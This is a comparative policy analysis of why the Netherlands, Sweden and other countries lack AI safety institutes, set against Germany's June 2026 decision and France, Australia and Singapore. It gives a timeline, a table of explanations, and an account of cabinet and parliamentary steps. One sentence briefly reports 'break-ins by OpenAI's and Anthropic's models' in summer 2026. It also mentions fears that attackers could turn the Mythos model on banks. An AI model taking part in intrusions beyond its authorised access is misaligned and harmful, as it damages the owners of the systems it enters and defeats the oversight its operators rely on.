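Most of the eleven governments never decided against an AI safety institute, so nobody had to write down why they don't have one. If a member of parliament later asks, a minister will give the best reason available, which may have had nothing to do with it. In August 2026, for example, Aerdts named the AI Office as the supervisor of the most capable models. The Office had gained its enforcement powers only four weeks earlier, so those powers cannot explain why the Netherlands had no institute in 2024, though the expectation of them might.

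### Refusal, delay and inattention

A government may lack an institute because it refused to found one, postponed the decision, or never seriously considered the question. A refusal should leave a record, such as a letter to parliament rejecting the idea or a budget paper in which the finance ministry removes the funding. No such document is known from any of the eleven countries. Sweden comes closest, because its government had a costed proposal and left it out of the AI strategy without comment.

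Delay leaves a longer written record: a study, a deadline for it, a promise to report back to parliament, and often a new deadline. The Dutch cabinet has produced all of these.

Inattention is the hardest explanation to prove because it leaves little record. A strategy that doesn't mention an institute could come from a minister who had never heard of the idea or from one who had quietly dropped it. The best evidence is a complaint made at the time, and there is one from the Netherlands. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, wrote that the government had a "blind spot" for AI. They wanted a council of independent experts to advise on its opportunities and risks, and the lower house adopted their motion. Kathmann was in opposition and had reason to criticize the government. But even these critics did not ask for anyone to test models, which suggests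 that few people in The Hague were thinking about testing in the autumn of 2025.

No document of these kinds is known from Italy, Spain, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland or New Zealand. Outsiders can only infer why these countries have not founded institutes by comparing them with similar countries that have.

### Germany's two years without an institute

"Reversal" is a slightly misleading word for what Germany did in 2026, because no German government had announced that it did not want an institute. Olaf Scholz's coalition signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but had not founded an institute when it collapsed on 6 November, two weeks before the international network began in San Francisco. Friedrich Merz did not take office until May 2025.

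The change of government explains only part of the delay. Scholz had more than five months between the Seoul summit and his coalition's collapse, and Merz took another thirteen months to decide. The BSI was working on AI security throughout this time, so officials may have thought Germany was already covering the subject.

In October 2025, Baum and his colleagues proposed a broad institute that would connect the existing authorities and research centres. The proposal gave the government a usable design, but no decision followed for eight months. Some of the researchers' employers also stood to gain if the institute came to Saarbrücken, where CISPA is based and DFKI has a large site. By September 2026, the city was competing with Munich, Berlin and Darmstadt to host it, according to Wählisch.

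### Mythos and the National Security Council

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Germans debated whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system. Wählisch reports that the debate brought the issue wider attention. On 8 June, just under nine weeks after the announcement, the National Security Council decided to found the institute.

Merz's coalition had created the council fairly recently, and the chancellor chairs it. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is to bring together Germany's capacity to analyse modern AI models. The council also wanted a review of the laws that prepare the country for crises. The government was therefore treating AI testing as part of national security, and the decision did not have to compete with requests for research funding.

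Two developments came too late to have prompted Germany's decision to found an institute. The American export order for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on 12 June, four days after the decision, and the public learned of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models later in the summer. These events may have encouraged the government to start the institute quickly.

It is harder to say whether Mythos prompted Germany's decision. Pralle and colleagues read the decision as referring mainly to the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models, which fits the public alarm over Mythos. They also present it as carrying out the Seoul commitment, but a commitment from 2024 cannot explain why Germany acted in June 2026 and not a year earlier. But officials may have been preparing the decision before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. A ministry file from the previous winter could settle the question.

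On the public evidence, Mythos probably gave the government a reason to hurry. The government could move quickly because researchers had already described what an institute might look like, and because the chancellor now chaired a body that could make the decision.

### What Germany has founded so far

The government announced the institute's start on 31 August, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported it the same day. But Pralle and colleagues cite a digital ministry spokesperson who said in early August that the institute's core at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency was already operating. It was also in contact with counterparts in France and Britain and with the EU AI Office.

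Since June, Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary, has indicated that the institute will cover more subjects and have more capacity, and the digital ministry has confirmed this for a second phase. The ministry also wants the institute to assess the opportunities that advanced models offer Germany. These assessments could help a minister decide whether to use a model, but they will take up the time of a team that has to borrow its staff.

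The government has not settled the institute's legal form. A virtual institution without its own legal personality can't employ anyone or sign a contract, so one of the two agencies has to do so on its behalf. An American company that wanted a confidentiality agreement would then be signing with an enforcement authority, and might want a clause barring any regulatory use of what it shares.

The state-owned company that Bitkom proposed could sign agreements in its own name and offer better pay. But because it would be outside the administration, it would be less close to government and might find it harder to obtain secret information from the intelligence services. Clear rules on security clearance could reduce this problem.

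The government has also not chosen a permanent location, although Berlin's business agency has already celebrated. Munich points to its technology companies, Darmstadt to its engineers and cybersecurity experts, and Saarbrücken to its computer scientists. The nearby federal ministries are a good argument for Berlin, because the institute is meant to advise the government on security. Until the government chooses, specialists with families may hesitate to apply for permanent posts.

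As of early December, Germany's institute has no publicly known budget or permanent staff of its own, so it is not yet a dedicated one. It also has not published an evaluation. Publishing one would show that developers are giving it useful access.

### The Dutch review

The Dutch process began before Mythos. After its plan for an advisory council failed, the cabinet had a unit called the Digitale Doetank (roughly "digital do-tank") lead a study across several ministries. Van Weel and Aerdts said the study was about how to set up an independent institute on the British model. It is separate from TNO's study of AI safety.

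Members of parliament wanted to move faster. In April 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann asked about Mythos and requested answers before a cybersecurity discussion on 20 May. The ministers replied on 1 June, saying they had not received all the information in time. On 17 June, five days after the American export order, El Boujdaini and Oualhadj sent a longer list of questions, according to the official answers, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (2026). Both belong to D66, the prime minister's party.

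They asked whether the government would found an institute to test frontier models and give it suitable powers. They also wanted a timetable for this and several other AI plans before budget day in September. Aerdts answered on 31 August that the cabinet would wait for the report before deciding whether to found an institute and what its tasks and powers would be. The cabinet would also consider the bodies that already advise on AI and cybersecurity, so it could still give one of them a new task after the review.

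Prime Minister Jetten went further on 17 September, when he responded favourably to a proposal from Dassen, the leader of Volt. AI was constantly in the news at the time. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Nicolaï, 2026) lists five articles about its dangers that the newspaper NRC published between 11 and 18 September. One was an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who called the situation "code red". A week after Jetten spoke, the seven Dutch organisations issued their joint warning about AI-driven cyberattacks.

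Jetten's support was not a cabinet decision, and the joint institute he prefers would require other governments to agree. He also leads a minority government, as The Hague Insider noted that week, so he needs opposition support to pass a budget.

In November, the two finance ministers, Eelco Heinen and Eelco Eerenberg, tried to win more votes in parliament. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet trekt miljoenen uit voor politie en AI* (2026) reports that they proposed spending tens of millions of euros on the police, prosecutors and plans for AI. The proposals were part of a tax plan that parliament might still have rejected. This suggests that the cabinet can find money for AI when it needs votes, but there is no sign that any of it was for a safety institute.

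Three days later, on 6 November, Aerdts sent parliament the cabinet's general paper on AI, which still only promised to examine the idea. Gore-Langton found only one funding figure in it, €120 million for a European project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. Dassen called the paper "a toothless tiger". According to IO+, an institute would identify and deal with new risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation. This could become a wider task than testing frontier models, and fighting disinformation as well would leave a team less time for testing.

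The advisory report was due in December, but no findings or later decision are publicly known. The Netherlands has therefore delayed its decision, and could still decide against an institute.

Germany made its decision before settling much of the design, whereas the Dutch cabinet wants to see a design first. The Dutch approach is more careful with public money and may avoid some of the questions Germany has left open, but it also means that six months after the German decision, the Netherlands still has nobody assigned to test the next model.

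### Four countries that did found one

France announced INESIA, which links four existing bodies, on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an AI summit in Paris. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate lead the institute. France created it even though it knew that the Commission would supervise frontier models, because the AI Act had been in force for six months. France also has its own leading developer, Mistral. Within two weeks of the announcement, President Macron presented plans for €109 billion of AI investment, most of it private.

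Australia took longer to act, announcing an institute only in November 2025 although it had helped found the network in 2024. The government set aside A$29.9 million (about £15 million), enough to fund a minimum testing team for one to two and a half years at the costs estimated earlier. In its national AI plan that December, it dropped a proposal for new mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely mainly on existing law. This approach to regulation is close to New Zealand's, but New Zealand has no institute.

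Singapore has about six million people, roughly as many as Denmark. In 2024, it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. Singapore had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million (about £30 million). The centre already had researchers and a budget, so Singapore could begin without creating a new body.

Kenya was a founding member of the network even though its economy is about half the size of New Zealand's and its income per person about a twentieth as high. A government can therefore join without much money. But membership is weak evidence of how much testing Kenya can do, and a poor country may still be unable to afford a laboratory like Britain's.

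### Which explanations survive

The four usual explanations for having no institute are cost, the EU's legal authority, industrial priorities and scepticism about catastrophic risk. In the table, an explanation survives for a country without an institute if it fits what the government did, and fails for a country that founded one despite the supposed obstacle. "No test" means that the obstacle was absent or too small to matter.

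| Country | Cost | EU competence | Industrial priorities | Scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, none until 2026 | Fails: it could always afford one | Fails: it started one as the AI Office gained its powers | Fails: it supports building and testing together | No evidence |
| Netherlands, undecided | Weak: affordable, but the cabinet is cautious with money | Partly survives: the cabinet refers to the AI Office | Weak: the cabinet also refused money for building | Weak: the study began despite the doubts of 2024 |
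| Sweden, left out of the strategy | Weak: the proposal was cheap | Possible: the government gave no reason | Survives: the new money went mainly to building and use | Weak: the sceptical commission wanted an institute |
| Italy, Spain | Weak: both have larger economies than the Netherlands | Possible | No evidence | No evidence |
| Denmark, Finland, Ireland | Possible | Possible | No evidence | No evidence |
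| Norway, Switzerland | Weak: both are very rich | Fails: neither is in the EU | No evidence | No evidence |
| New Zealand | Survives | Fails: not in the EU | No evidence | No evidence |
| France, 2025 | No test: large economy | Fails | Fails | No evidence |
| Australia, 2025 | No test: large economy | No test: not in the EU | Fails: it was also promoting AI | No evidence |
| Singapore, 2024 | Fails: about as many people as Denmark | No test: not in the EU | Fails: it was also promoting AI | No evidence |
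| Kenya, in the network since 2024 | Fails for membership, unclear for testing | No test: not in the EU | No evidence | No evidence |

These comparisons can show that an obstacle is not decisive, but they cannot show that it had no influence anywhere. For example, Singapore could afford an institute, but a Finnish finance minister might still have thought one too expensive.

EU competence is the explanation that fits the dates worst. If a strong European supervisor made national institutes unnecessary, governments should have lost interest in them as the AI Office grew stronger. But Germany started its institute four weeks after the Office gained its powers, and Jetten publicly supported a Dutch one soon afterwards. The German government describes its institute as complementing the AI Act's supervision. EU competence probably matters more in small member states, where busy ministers can cite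 it as an acceptable reason not to take up the subject.

Industrial priorities explain Sweden's choice better than any other country's. The Dutch government also often talks about building European AI, but has often been unwilling to pay for it. In March 2026 it told parliament it had no room in the budget to join the European tender for AI gigafactories, and in August Aerdts repeated that private investors should pay for them. Meanwhile, France and Germany were working with the Commission on a new public-private company to develop advanced AI. Both countries have founded institutes, so the governments keenest to build AI also test it.

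Scepticism about catastrophic risk is the hardest explanation to test, because ministers seldom explain a decision by saying they don't believe in a danger. But alarm about cyberattacks on banks was enough for Germany to found an institute, so a government could do the same without becoming less sceptical about catastrophe.

Together, the four explanations account fairly well for the choices of New Zealand and Sweden, and could account for those of Denmark, Finland and Ireland. They do not explain why Germany waited two years and then acted within nine weeks, because its wealth and its place in the EU did not change over that time.

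### A minister who wants one

Most of these countries may lack an institute because no powerful politician wanted one. Britain had such a politician in Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who called the Bletchley summit. Macron was about to host the Paris summit when France announced INESIA. South Korea and India also founded institutes within about a year of hosting their summits. Hosting a summit gives a leader a personal interest in the subject and a deadline for having something to announce.

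None of the eleven countries had hosted one of these summits by 2026. Switzerland has offered to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. If the Swiss government founds an institute in the coming year, the link between hosting a summit and founding an institute will look stronger. Hosting is not necessary, though, since Singapore, Canada and Australia founded institutes without hosting a summit.

This explanation can easily become circular, because one can infer how much leaders wanted an institute from whether they founded one. A fair test needs a politician who declared support before the decision. Jetten did so in September, and his cabinet was still studying the idea in November. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although two months is a short time and a minority government has less freedom than most.

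Which minister is responsible may matter more. In Germany, the chancellor's own council made the decision. In the Netherlands, the subject falls to Aerdts, a state secretary, who ranks below a full minister and shares the security side with colleagues. In Sweden, Slottner was responsible for digital government and the use of AI. A politician whose job is to spread the use of AI is unlikely to spend scarce money on finding its faults unless someone more senior asks.

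### An event that forces the question

The other rival explanation is that governments had no compelling reason to act until something frightened them. Germany fits this well. Several other governments took smaller steps in 2026. Sweden gave its signals intelligence agency new tasks in July, Jetten declared his support in September, and Norway signed its agreement with Britain in November.

However, an alarming event is neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to found an institute. Mythos was news everywhere, but only Germany responded by founding one. Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand announced nothing comparable. Japan, Canada and Singapore had founded their institutes in 2024, before any incident on this scale.

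How a government responds to such an event seems to depend on how well prepared it is. Germany had a recent design, two agencies with suitable staff and a council that could decide quickly. Sweden also had a proposal from 2024, but its government had just published a strategy that left it out, and the signals intelligence agency was ready to take on the cyber part. The Dutch cabinet had commissioned a design but had not yet received it, so even a willing prime minister had little to approve.

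This account fits the three best-documented cases, but other explanations could also fit so few cases. The Dutch report offers a better test because it will give the cabinet the design it lacked. If the cabinet then founds an institute within a few months, poor preparation was probably the main obstacle. If it does nothing despite having a workable plan and the prime minister's support, cost and the difficulties of minority government will deserve more weight.
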